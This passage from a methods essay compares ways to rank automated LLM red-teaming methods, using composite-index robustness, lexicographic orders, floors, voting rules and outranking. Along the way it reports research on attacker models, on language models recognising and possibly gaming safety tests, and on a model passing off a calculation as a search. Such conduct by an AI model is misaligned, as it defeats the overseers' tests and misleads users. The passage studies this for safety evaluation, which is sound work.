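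A comparison that holds at any weights is the same thing as dominance. For the remaining pairs, a later version of the paper by Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, measures how robust each comparison is. The permitted weights are mixtures of the chosen weights and any others:

Permitted weights = (1 − ε) × chosen weights + ε × any weights

If ε is 0, only the chosen weights count, and if ε is 1, all weights do. The robustness r of a comparison is the largest ε at which no permitted weights reverse it:

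r = gap / (gap + largest opposing difference)

The gap is the leader's advantage at the chosen weights. The opposing difference is the other option's biggest lead on any single criterion.

With the swing weights from the previous section, A led B by 0.074. B's biggest lead is on realism, where its rescaled score is 1.00 and A's is 0.12, a difference of 0.88. So r = 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.88), or about 0.08, which makes A's first place fragile. If the group had given the realism swing 80 points instead of 60, B would have won. A's lead over C is safer, with a robustness of 0.36.

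Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, studies how quickly rankings diverge as the set of permitted weights grows. For the invented methods, the weights permitted at ε = 0.10 can reverse the order of two of the ten pairs, A against B and E against C. At 0.20 they can reverse three pairs, and at 0.40 six. The order of three pairs never changes, because A, B and E each dominate D.

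A single ε treats departures in every direction alike, though a group may be much surer of some weights than others. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) starts from agreed minimum and maximum weights. Suppose the group can't settle on exact weights but agrees that coverage should have at least 0.40 and realism at most 0.35. On the same rescaled columns, A then comes first for any weights within those limits. Agreed limits are more useful than randomly drawn weights because they reflect a judgement that members can defend or dispute.

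### Why the HDI is steadier than the invented table

Indices are often less sensitive to weights than their critics suggest. Foster and colleagues found that 69.8% of comparisons between the 177 countries in the 2004 HDI came out the same whatever the weights. If the three criteria were independent and had no ties, only a quarter would. Countries with long life expectancy tend to have good schools and high incomes, so different weights mostly lead to the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in such cases. The Global Index on Responsible AI was also particularly stable at the top and bottom.

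Some of this stability may come from double counting, since adding columns that provide little new information can make an index more robust. For this reason, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013) treat robustness and redundancy together in *Composite Indices*.

Even when a ranking is stable overall, the order of its top places, where the choice matters, can also depend on the weights. Among the top ten countries in the 2004 HDI, only four of the 45 pairwise comparisons held under all weights. Rich countries easily outrank poor ones on every component, but countries near the top have similar totals and different strengths, so changing the weights can reorder them.

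Criteria for red-teaming methods can conflict even more, as the trade-off between long audits and realistic ones showed. In the invented table, the correlation is −0.20 between coverage and diversity, −0.22 between coverage and realism, and 0.09 between diversity and realism. The average among the HDI indicators was 0.74. Without D, which scores badly on everything, all three correlations in the table fall to between −0.44 and −0.50. The choice among A, B and C therefore depends on the weights, though they hardly matter for rejecting D.

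## Can one criterion come first?

Evaluators who can't agree on weights may still agree on which criterion matters most, and a lexicographic ordering needs only that judgement. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, defines the rule for any list of criteria. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a method's scores, listed by priority:

x ranks above y if xₖ > yₖ for the smallest k at which xₖ and yₖ differ

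No two of the invented methods tie in any column, so the criterion that comes first decides the whole order, as a dictator in Arrow's sense would. A wins if coverage comes first, C if diversity does, and B if realism does. E can't win under any priority order because it doesn't have the best score on any criterion.

### The smallest lead outweighs everything else

Giving coverage strict priority goes much further than saying it matters most. Under strict priority, a method that covers 81 risk cells with nearly identical attacks, none of which passes as real, would rank above A, which covers 80.

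On continuous scales, no single score can express a priority this strict, as Debreu showed in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* (1954). The usual proof supposes that some formula V does match the coverage-first ranking, and derives a contradiction:

1. At each level of coverage, a method with perfect realism gets a higher V than one with no realism, so the values of V at that level span an interval.
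2. Intervals for different levels of coverage can't overlap, because a method with more coverage must outscore every method with less.
3. Each interval contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each level of coverage has a fraction of its own.
4. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so V can't exist.

The ordering is still coherent, since Mandler proves that a lexicographic ordering is complete and transitive whenever each criterion is. But by Debreu's result, no exchange rate between the criteria can reproduce it. However heavily a weighted score favours coverage, a small enough lead in coverage will lose to a large lead in realism.

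Real scores come in steps, so a formula can copy the ordering for a particular experiment. If the evaluator measures realism with 400 pairings per method, this score ranks methods by coverage and uses realism only to break ties:

V = 401 × (risk cells covered) + (pairings won)

With 4,000 pairings, the multiplier would have to be at least 4,001. The implied value of a risk cell therefore depends on how many pairings the evaluator had the resources to include, which is a poor reason to value the cell more.

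Sampling noise makes strict priority worse. Suppose two methods both have a true realism of 0.18, and the evaluator estimates each from 400 pairings. The estimates will tie only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, chance decides the order, even if one method's findings are far more varied. Diversity scores have so many decimals that they almost never tie.

Methods tie on coverage more often, especially when the grid is coarse, so the choice of grid affects how often the later criteria count. AutoPI's full search and PIMiner both reached all six classes of attack, so a coverage-first ordering would have ranked them by the second criterion. On the finer lists of techniques and sub-techniques, it would have ranked them by coverage alone.

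### Treating small gaps as ties

An evaluator could try to repair the rule by treating small differences as ties. For example, realism could come first, with diversity deciding whenever two methods differ in realism by less than 0.10. That is about the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level with 100 pairings per method and realism near 0.15.

The repaired rule gives these results for A, B and E.

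| Pair | Realism gap | Deciding criterion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 0.06 | Diversity | A |
| E and B | 0.09 | Diversity | E |
| B and A | 0.15 | Realism | B |

A beats E, E beats B, and B beats A, so no ranking of the three is possible. C beats all the other methods under this rule, so an evaluator who needs only a winner could still choose C. But if C were unusable, no remaining method would beat all the others.

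Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the higher-scoring of two applicants if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Tversky noted that the rule is especially appealing when scores are noisy, and red-teaming researchers might adopt it for the same reason. The rule can cycle because small gaps add up to a large one, which is also why epsilon-dominance isn't transitive. Mandler's theorem doesn't apply because it requires each criterion to be transitive in its ties as well.

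Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. He used five gambles, which ranged in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. From 18 students he selected eight who had seemed inconsistent in a trial session, and each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight produced cycles. They tended to take the higher payoff when the odds were close and the better odds when the odds were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their choices had obeyed it.

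*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies, and argues that unambiguous evidence of such cycles is still lacking. Whether or not people's preferences form cycles, an evaluator who applies the rule to the invented table will get one.

### Fixed bands

Grouping the scores into fixed bands avoids cycles. Each method belongs to exactly one band, so if A and E share a band, and E and B do, then A and B do too. The banded scores are complete and transitive, so by Mandler's theorem the resulting order is also complete and transitive.

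The evaluator now has to choose where the bands begin. In the table below, every realism band is 0.10 wide, a method on the boundary between two bands belongs to the higher one, and methods within each band are ranked by diversity.

| Edges of the realism bands | Order |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | B, C, A, E, D |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 | B, C, E, A, D |
| 0.06, 0.16, 0.26 | C, E, B, A, D |

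Moving the band edges by a few hundredths changes the winner from B to C. Bands also make a small change across an edge count more than a larger change within a band. With the edges in the first row, C could improve its realism from 0.11 to 0.19 without gaining a place, but going from 0.18 to 0.20 would lift it above B. A is exactly on an edge, so it would fall behind E if it won 39 of 400 pairings instead of 40. An estimate for a method on an edge lands on the wrong side about half the time.

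These problems are easier to accept when the edge of a band means something. For example, a band that starts at a realism of 0.50 would contain the tests that no one can tell from real use, but the edge at 0.16 has no such meaning.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum score that a method must reach on a criterion to be considered. As with a priority, high scores on other criteria can't make up for a low score on this one, but with a floor this applies only to scores below the minimum. Above it, a small gain on the criterion doesn't outweigh everything else.

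Suppose an evaluator requires coverage of at least 0.50, diversity of at least 0.40 and realism of at least 0.15. A fails on realism, B on diversity, C on coverage, and D on diversity and realism. Only E passes, even though no weighted sum of the raw scores would rank it first. An evaluator who sets floors can therefore select a method that is adequate on all three criteria without being outstanding on any of them.

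If the evaluator raises the realism floor to 0.17, none of the five methods passes, and it may be sensible to look for better ones. An evaluator who must choose from the five can relax a floor, but the winner depends on which one. Lowering the realism floor back to 0.15 selects E, lowering the diversity floor to 0.30 selects B, and lowering the coverage floor to 0.40 selects C. Anyone who sets the floors after seeing the results can make any undominated method win by using its scores as the floors. Evaluators should therefore fix the floors in advance, along with the order in which they would relax them.

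A small difference in score can also decide whether a method clears a floor. E clears the realism floor of 0.15 by only 0.01, and with 400 pairings its estimate would miss the floor more than a quarter of the time. The evaluator has to decide whether to require evidence that a method passes or evidence that it fails. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* requires evidence of failure. It counts an attacker's variety as reduced only if a 95% confidence interval supports a figure below 75% of the untrained attacker's variety. If the evaluator instead required evidence of passing, E would need far more pairings.

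When several methods pass, the evaluator can choose the one that does best on a remaining criterion. This table shows the highest diversity among the passing methods as the realism floor rises, with the coverage floor fixed at 0.50.

| Realism floor | Methods that pass | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, D, E | A (0.50) |
| 0.12 | B, E | E (0.45) |
| 0.20 | B | B (0.30) |
| 0.26 | None | None |

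The table shows how much diversity is lost with each gain in realism. Moving from A to E gains 0.06 in realism and loses 0.05 in diversity, while moving from E to B gains 0.09 and loses another 0.15. An evaluator who sees these figures may decide that the higher realism floor isn't worth the lost diversity. The evaluator still has to judge trade-offs, but only a few actual ones, instead of choosing a rate for every possible case.

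### Floors inside red-teaming methods

Some automated methods build floors into their own search. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, train an attacker model with an objective of this form:

maximise variety, subject to average unsafe score ≥ threshold and average gibberish score ≤ limit

A safety classifier assigns the unsafe score. Zhao and colleagues see little reason to prefer a response that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, because classifiers are imperfect and people might find the lower-scoring one worse. Once the average score reaches the threshold, the attacker gains nothing by raising it further and can concentrate on variety.

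Zhao and colleagues compared DiveR-CT with Curiosity Red Teaming (CRT), which adds up weighted rewards for unsafe responses and for novelty. They tuned CRT's weights to bring its lower success rates close to DiveR-CT's. The table shows success rates and the mean semantic distance between successful attacks.

| DiveR-CT threshold | DiveR-CT success | DiveR-CT distance | CRT success | CRT distance |
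|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.402 | 44.4% | 0.355 |
| 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.391 | 69.2% | 0.363 |
| 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.378 | 86.8% | 0.360 |

DiveR-CT's threshold predicts its success rate quite well, but CRT's weight doesn't correspond as directly to a success rate. On two better-defended Llama models, CRT's success rate dropped sharply at its default weight, while DiveR-CT could still reach the rate Zhao and colleagues aimed for. A fixed weight can therefore have very different effects on different targets.

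The floors account for only part of the extra variety. DiveR-CT also rewards novelty differently, by comparing each attack with its nearest neighbours instead of with all earlier attacks. When Zhao and colleagues gave CRT a similar novelty reward, its distance rose to 0.387 at a success rate of 48.1%, closing about two thirds of the gap in the first row.

During training, DiveR-CT enforces each floor with a multiplier, a penalty that grows while the attacker violates the floor and shrinks once it complies. Each multiplier is an exchange rate set automatically during training. Multipliers wouldn't work for choosing from the invented table, because they are weights, and no weights put E first. With a short list of methods, checking the floors directly is better.

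*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reverses the roles:

maximise Σ wⱼ × (vulnerability score in threat category j), subject to diversity ≥ δ, coverage ≥ γ and a limit on the number of prompts

This method maximizes unsafe scores while keeping variety above a minimum, or floor. It still weights threat categories by importance, so a high score on one threat can make up for a low score on another, but its main qualities can't compensate for each other in this way. Its ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time, suggest that the diversity floor stops the search from repeating a few templates and that the coverage floor stops it from missing whole categories. The form of the objective doesn't determine which quality should have the floor. The two methods make opposite choices, and each can be reasonable for a different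 purpose.

Without a floor, a quality left out of the objective can deteriorate. *Attacker Diversity Reduction* trained an attacker only on success, and its attacks became less varied while its success rate kept rising. A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared training against a fixed target with training against one that learned to defend itself. After 12 rounds, the attacker had kept 49.6% of its original variety against the fixed target and 89.1% against the learning one, so updating the target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so a success-only reward kept favouring attacks similar to those that had already worked.

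Petri sets a minimum level of realism. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, its realism filter scores each of the auditor's moves and triggers a revision if the score falls below a threshold. Their own refinement procedure doesn't stop at a threshold. They suggest that stopping once a move is realistic enough could save money and might also limit drift from the intended scenario.

### The case for putting realism first

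Safety tests are useful only if a model's behaviour in the test is informative about its behaviour in real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, point out that this may not hold when a model realises it is being tested. They cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said it suspected a test too often for the results to be reliable. For that evaluator, no amount of coverage or diversity could make up for the lack of realism.

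Heidari and colleagues also looked for signs of awareness inside six open models. In all six, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations using the model's internal activations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts expressed no suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses expressed any. The classifier may have partly detected differences in style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats. Even so, the result is a reason not to base a realism floor on voiced suspicion alone.

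Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress voiced awareness of being tested. In some cases the model became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes similar interventions by Abdelnabi and Salem, with effects that varied in size and direction between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition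 are separate abilities.

These findings are compatible, because a model's statements about a test may be only weakly related to the internal state that the interventions changed. But they don't show that unrealistic tests always make a model look safer. The error could go either way, so an evaluator can't correct for it just by adding a safety margin to the results.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked how well realistic tests predict behaviour after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. When GPT-5.2 was asked to identify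 tests, it flagged nearly all transcripts from traditional evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

This is good evidence for realistic testing, but the gap between 92% and 54% doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. The challenging prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models had misbehaved on them, so they didn't represent ordinary use. The method's worst forecast shows more directly why a realistic environment matters. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off a browser calculation as a search 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

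### When unrealistic tests are enough

Even if models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, realism need not take strict priority. Suppose, going by the realism scores, that the target recognises 80% of A's tests and 50% of B's, and that it misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. In 100 tests, A then has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure and B has a 92% chance. A would need 250 tests to match B's 100, because each method would then have 50 tests that the target didn't recognise. More tests can make up for lower realism as long as recognition is random. But if the target always recognises the scenarios in which it would do the most harm, extra tests won't reveal those failures, and a floor on realism is the right response.

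Realism matters less when the danger comes from people who misuse the system, because they do not need to write like ordinary users. If a bizarre prompt makes the target comply, a criminal can send the same prompt, whatever the target believes about the situation. The tester still has to respect the threat model, since a failure that requires access no outsider could have is weak evidence about misuse. Within those limits, one confirmed failure is enough to show that the target can fail, however the tester found it.

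When the worry is that a model might misbehave unprompted, a failure is harder to interpret if the model recognised the test. The model may have treated the scenario as a game, so the failure deserves investigation but is weak evidence of how often the model would do the same in real use. A clean result is even weaker evidence, because a model that games its tests would also behave well in a test it recognised. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game their tests, so they still see a use for long, less realistic audits.

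The priority changes again for very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is only about 10%, even if the simulation is perfectly realistic. They therefore regard traditional stress tests as crucial for rare risks, and recommend realistic simulation for estimating how often more common failures will occur.

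Which criterion comes first therefore depends on the risk. An evaluator concerned with misuse could drop realism from the invented table once the tests fit the threat model, leaving only A and C as candidates. An evaluator concerned with unprompted misbehaviour might set a realism floor of 0.15, which would exclude A.

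## Do voting between criteria and outranking methods do better?

An evaluator who can't settle on exchange rates between criteria, and doesn't want one criterion to override the rest, can rank the methods on each criterion and combine the rankings with a voting rule. The rule uses only the rankings, so changing a criterion's unit has no effect, and nobody has to decide how many risk cells a gain in realism is worth.

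### Majority, average rank and win rate

Pairwise majority ranks one method above another if more criteria favour the first. In the invented table, this produces the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Other voting rules always give a ranking, though it may contain ties. One averages each method's places across the columns. The Borda count does the same with points. With n methods, first place on a criterion earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place none. Many benchmarks use the mean win rate instead:

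Win rate = comparisons won / (number of rivals × number of criteria)

Each Borda point is a win over one rival on one criterion, so all three calculations give the same order when no column contains ties. The table shows the results for the invented methods, first without D and then with it.

| Method | Sum of ranks, without D | Win rate, without D | Sum of ranks, with D | Win rate, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
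| A | 7 | 56% | 7 | 67% |
| B | 7 | 56% | 7 | 67% |
| C | 7 | 56% | 8 | 58% |
| E | 9 | 33% | 9 | 50% |
| D | – | – | 14 | 8% |

A, B and C tie until we add D. D covers more risk cells than C, so C drops a place on coverage and falls behind A and B overall. This happens even though D is worse than A on every criterion and A, B and C have not changed.

Pairwise majority avoids this problem because the order of two methods depends only on their own scores. But adding a method can still break the overall ranking. Without C, the majority order is A, B, E, D, with no cycle. Adding C doesn't change those comparisons, but A no longer wins because C beats it.

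In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often adding systems to a ranking changes the order of two already in it. They took 30 systems from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, started with two chosen at random and added the others one by one. Under Borda, the order of the first two changed about eight times per run on average. It changed about three times under two majority-based rules: Copeland, which subtracts a system's defeats from its victories, and minimax, which scores a system only by its heaviest defeat. With an ordinary average of the scores, the order never changed.

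The majority rules were steadier partly because they left more ties. Copeland left six of the GLUE systems tied, and minimax left 21. In the invented table, Copeland ties A, B and C, and minimax also ties E with them because no method beats E by more than two criteria to one.

### How often do majority rankings fail?

The most detailed evidence comes from Gordienko and colleagues, who used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. HELM, a project that runs many models through the same tests, had recorded each model's accuracy, running time and output length. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old.

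A subject counted as having a cycle if any three models formed one on any three of six metrics, and 51 of the 57 subjects did. Cycles are therefore easy to find with a search this wide, but a typical comparison may not contain one.

Gordienko and colleagues also looked for rank flips under the average-rank rule. In each subject they ranked the 15 most accurate models by accuracy, running time and length, then added one more model. In 44 subjects, this changed the order of at least two of the original 15. In high-school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on running time.

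To see how often majority voting works, they then tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics in every subject, for a total of 198,702 cases. The majority ranking was transitive in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. Larger comparisons were transitive less often. With three metrics, the share fell from 98.3% for three models to 80.0% for nine.

The choice of metrics mattered too. Four of the six metrics in this test were variants of accuracy, and the other two measured efficiency. The table shows the share of cases with each property when three metrics voted. The two middle columns are for conditions that prevent cycles.

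| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

In the middle row, two nearly identical accuracy metrics can outvote the efficiency metric on almost every pair. The ranking is coherent mainly because it counts accuracy twice. An evaluator whose criteria really differ should expect a figure closer to the bottom row's than to the overall 93.65%.

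#### Three kinds of structure

Rankings are single-peaked if the evaluator can arrange the methods along a line so that, on each criterion, methods rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked one on either side. Among any three methods, the one in the middle of the line then never comes last. Rankings can be single-peaked even if a different method comes first on every criterion. In the subject of human aging, one version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on running time and another version of GPT-4 on length. That last model came second on the other two metrics, so it beat each rival on two of the three metrics. The rankings of the invented methods A, B and C are not single-peaked, because each method comes last on one criterion.

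Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more methods can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one whole group above the other. Which group is higher may differ between criteria. With three methods, this means one of them never comes in the middle. A, B and C each come in the middle once, so their rankings fail this test as well.

The last condition, near-consensus, holds when any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of methods. The invented table fails it, because any two columns disagree about at least four of the ten pairs.

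With an odd number of criteria and no ties, either of the first two conditions guarantees a majority ranking without cycles. Near-consensus guarantees one whenever there are at least three criteria.

#### From structure to a shortlist

Gordienko and colleagues turn these results into a protocol:

1. Test whether the rankings have one of the three structures. If they do, report the majority ranking.
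2. If they don't, check whether the majority ranking is complete and transitive anyway.
3. If it isn't, look for an option that beats every other.
4. If there is none, report the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, along with the conflicting comparisons inside it.

They tried the protocol on three benchmarks. For MMLU, the criteria were accuracy, running time and length. The other two benchmarks, PMLB and OpenML, compare classifiers. For PMLB they used accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and for OpenML they used accuracy, training time and prediction time. The last column includes cases that also have a full ranking.

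| Benchmark | Has a structure | Full majority ranking | One option beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

On 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without an overall winner, step 4 gave a group smaller than the full list.

These structures guarantee a majority ranking without cycles, but such a ranking often exists without them. On OpenML, only 4 of the 80 datasets had one of the structures, while 40 had a full majority ranking. An evaluator with a single finished table could therefore check for cycles directly, without first looking for a structure. Knowing the structure is more useful when it gives a reason to expect coherent rankings on the next target too.

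When there are several targets, the protocol first produces a majority ranking for each one. It then picks the most central of those rankings, much as a median picks the middle number. This last step can't be done if the majority vote produces a cycle on any target.

In the invented table, the first three steps find nothing. The smallest group is A, B and C, since each beats both D and E. Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing within the group by the application's main priority, so an evaluator who cares most about coverage would choose A. But the group leaves out E, the only method that met all three floors in the previous section.

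Sampling noise can also make a winner appear. With 100 pairings per method, C's estimated realism would overtake B's about 11% of the time, and C would then beat every other method. Gordienko and colleagues resampled MMLU's exam questions in cases that had a full ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

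All these figures concern language models and classifiers, not red-teaming methods, so we can't infer from them how often coverage, diversity and realism would produce a cycle. They suggest, however, that cycles are more common when criteria conflict.

### Disagreement makes rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt had earlier found a similar pattern with tasks as the voters. For each benchmark, they measured how much the order of the models differed between tasks. They call this difference "diversity", but it is unrelated to the variety of a method's attacks.

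Eleven of their benchmarks rank models by win rate. For these, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the rest for those that would change the order most if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the list. Benchmarks with more disagreement between tasks tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61.

For the other seven, which average the scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. On average this shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on the task, so it works like lowering the task's weight. The correlation with disagreement was 0.96. As with composite indices, weights matter most when the criteria conflict.

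Both searches looked for the worst case, so they show how much someone could achieve by choosing the additions or weights. A new entry usually has a smaller effect.

Win rates do offer some protection against another kind of gaming, which is training a model on the benchmark's tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median was 22 for win rate, 13 for the average score and 12 for pairwise majority.

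Three criteria give much less protection against an inflated score. If E's developer inflated E's coverage score enough to rank first on coverage, E would also come first by average rank, with a rank sum of 7 against 8 each for A, B and C. Under pairwise majority, E would still lose to C, so its developer would have to inflate E's score on a second criterion.

#### Who does a shortlist leave out?

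Ariel Procaccia's group has studied a different kind of stability, which concerns the people who use a ranking. On LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single quality score. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) imagine that 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The top three are a, b and c, the three that the minority likes least. In a second imagined population, the top three include each user's favourite, yet the totals for each pairwise comparison are the same as in the first. Bradley–Terry, pairwise majority and win rate can't distinguish the two populations, because they use only those totals.

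Haghtalab and colleagues call a shortlist of k models locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single outside model to every model on the list. To test the Bradley–Terry ranking, they simulated users from LMArena data, with preferences clustered by type of prompt. When users within each cluster were very similar, neither the top four nor the top five models formed a locally stable shortlist. The researchers report that their own ranking methods produced locally stable shortlists of every length in the simulation. Their proof gives a much weaker guarantee, since it only keeps the share of users who prefer any single outside model to the whole list below roughly 16/k, which is no limit for lists of 16 or fewer.

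An evaluation team could apply the idea if its members want red-teaming methods for different purposes. Suppose one member cares only about coverage, another only about diversity and a third only about realism. A shortlist of A and E would fail because two of the three members prefer C to both A and E. Any pair from A, B and C would pass.

### One vote each is also a weighting

Giving each criterion one vote avoids setting exchange rates between criteria, but it is still a choice to weight them equally. Gordienko and colleagues note that an evaluator can give a criterion more influence by counting its ranking several times.

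In the invented table, giving coverage extra votes changes nothing as long as each criterion has less than half of the votes, because any two can still outvote the third and the cycle remains. Once coverage has more than half, it decides every pair. No number of votes makes coverage count only somewhat more than the other criteria.

A quality also gets extra votes when several columns measure it. Rofin and colleagues suggest grouping related measures and dividing one vote among them, so three diversity measures would each get a third of a vote. The evaluator still has to decide which measures belong together.

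A vote also ignores the size of a lead, so a method that barely led B on coverage and diversity would win even if its tests almost never passed as real. Outranking methods are meant to prevent such results without setting a full exchange rate between the criteria.

### Concordance, discordance and veto

Bernard Roy and other French researchers developed outranking in the late 1960s, after finding weighted scores hard to use in practice. Their best-known methods form the ELECTRE family. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* describes the oldest, ELECTRE I, in which method x outranks method y if x passes two tests.

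The first test is concordance, which requires enough of the criteria to support x:

c(x, y) = (weight of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y) / (total weight) ≥ s

The second is non-discordance. On every criterion j where x is worse, its shortfall must stay below a veto threshold vⱼ:

(score of y on j) − (score of x on j) < vⱼ

Each criterion's weight is its number of votes, and s is the share of votes needed for a majority. With equal weights, no vetoes and s = 2/3, the rule reproduces the pairwise majorities of the invented table. If s = 1, x must be at least as good on every criterion, which is the same as dominance except when there are exact ties. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) points out that *ELECTRE* relations always respect dominance.

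Suppose a realism shortfall of 0.12 or more vetoes a win. A trails B by 0.15 on realism, so A no longer outranks B. B doesn't outrank A either, because it beats A only on realism. This breaks the cycle in B's favour, since B still outranks C, C still outranks A, and nothing outranks B. If the threshold is 0.16, A's shortfall is too small for a veto and the cycle remains.

A veto on another criterion can favour another method, as the table shows. Each row applies one veto on its own.

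| Veto | Blocked win | Method that nothing outranks | ELECTRE I shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, 0.12 | A over B | B | A, B |
| Realism, 0.16 | None | None | A, B, C |
| Coverage, 0.40 | C over A | A | A, C |
| Diversity, 0.40 | B over C | C | B, C |

The last column follows ELECTRE I's rule for choosing a shortlist. No method on the shortlist may outrank another, and each method left out must be outranked by at least one method on it. The rule first treats any methods that outrank one another in a cycle as a single method. With the realism veto at 0.12, A stays on the shortlist with B because only C outranks A, and C is left out because B outranks it.

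This makes the shortlist depend on which other methods are present. Without B, the same veto leaves C alone on the shortlist, since C outranks A, D and E. Adding B removes C and brings back A, although C still outranks A. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), co-written by Roy himself, lists dependence on irrelevant options and intransitivity among the family's weaknesses.

*How to select and how to rank projects* (Brans, Vincke and Mareschal, 1986) describes two versions of PROMETHEE, another family of outranking methods. Both use a function to turn each lead into a number from 0 to 1, so a small lead can count for less than a large one. The evaluator then calculates how strongly each method beats its rivals on average, and how strongly they beat it. PROMETHEE I ranks one method above another only if these two averages don't conflict, so it may leave some pairs unranked.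 PROMETHEE II subtracts the second average from the first and ranks every method. If every lead counts in full, however small, and the weights are equal, PROMETHEE II gives the same order as average rank. Adding D would then move C behind A and B again.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Critics have long objected that outranking methods are ad hoc, and the number of settings these methods need gives the objection some force. ELECTRE TRI, an outranking method that sorts options into categories, needs weights, boundaries between categories, a majority threshold and up to three further thresholds per criterion, as *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) sets out. Sorting red-teaming methods into just "acceptable" and "unacceptable" on three criteria could require 16 numbers.

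Those numbers make it possible to accept a method that narrowly misses one floor, which strict floors would exclude. Suppose the boundary consists of the earlier floors, 0.50 for coverage, 0.40 for diversity and 0.15 for realism, and a method must meet at least two of the three to outrank it. If no veto applies, A, B, C and E are acceptable and D is not. A's realism is 0.05 too low, but A is accepted because it meets the floors for coverage and diversity. A veto on shortfalls of 0.05 or more would exclude it again.

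Bouyssou replies to critics that later research has given the methods axiomatic foundations. He also sees little sense in searching for "true" thresholds, because decision-makers' preferences are often only partly formed. He treats the thresholds as a convention that helps people organise their judgements, and says the evaluator should check how the result changes when the thresholds vary. Figueira and colleagues add that the methods can handle scales with nothing in common, and that some can treat small differences as insignificant when data are imprecise. But they also say ELECTRE suits problems with more than five criteria, and the invented table has three.

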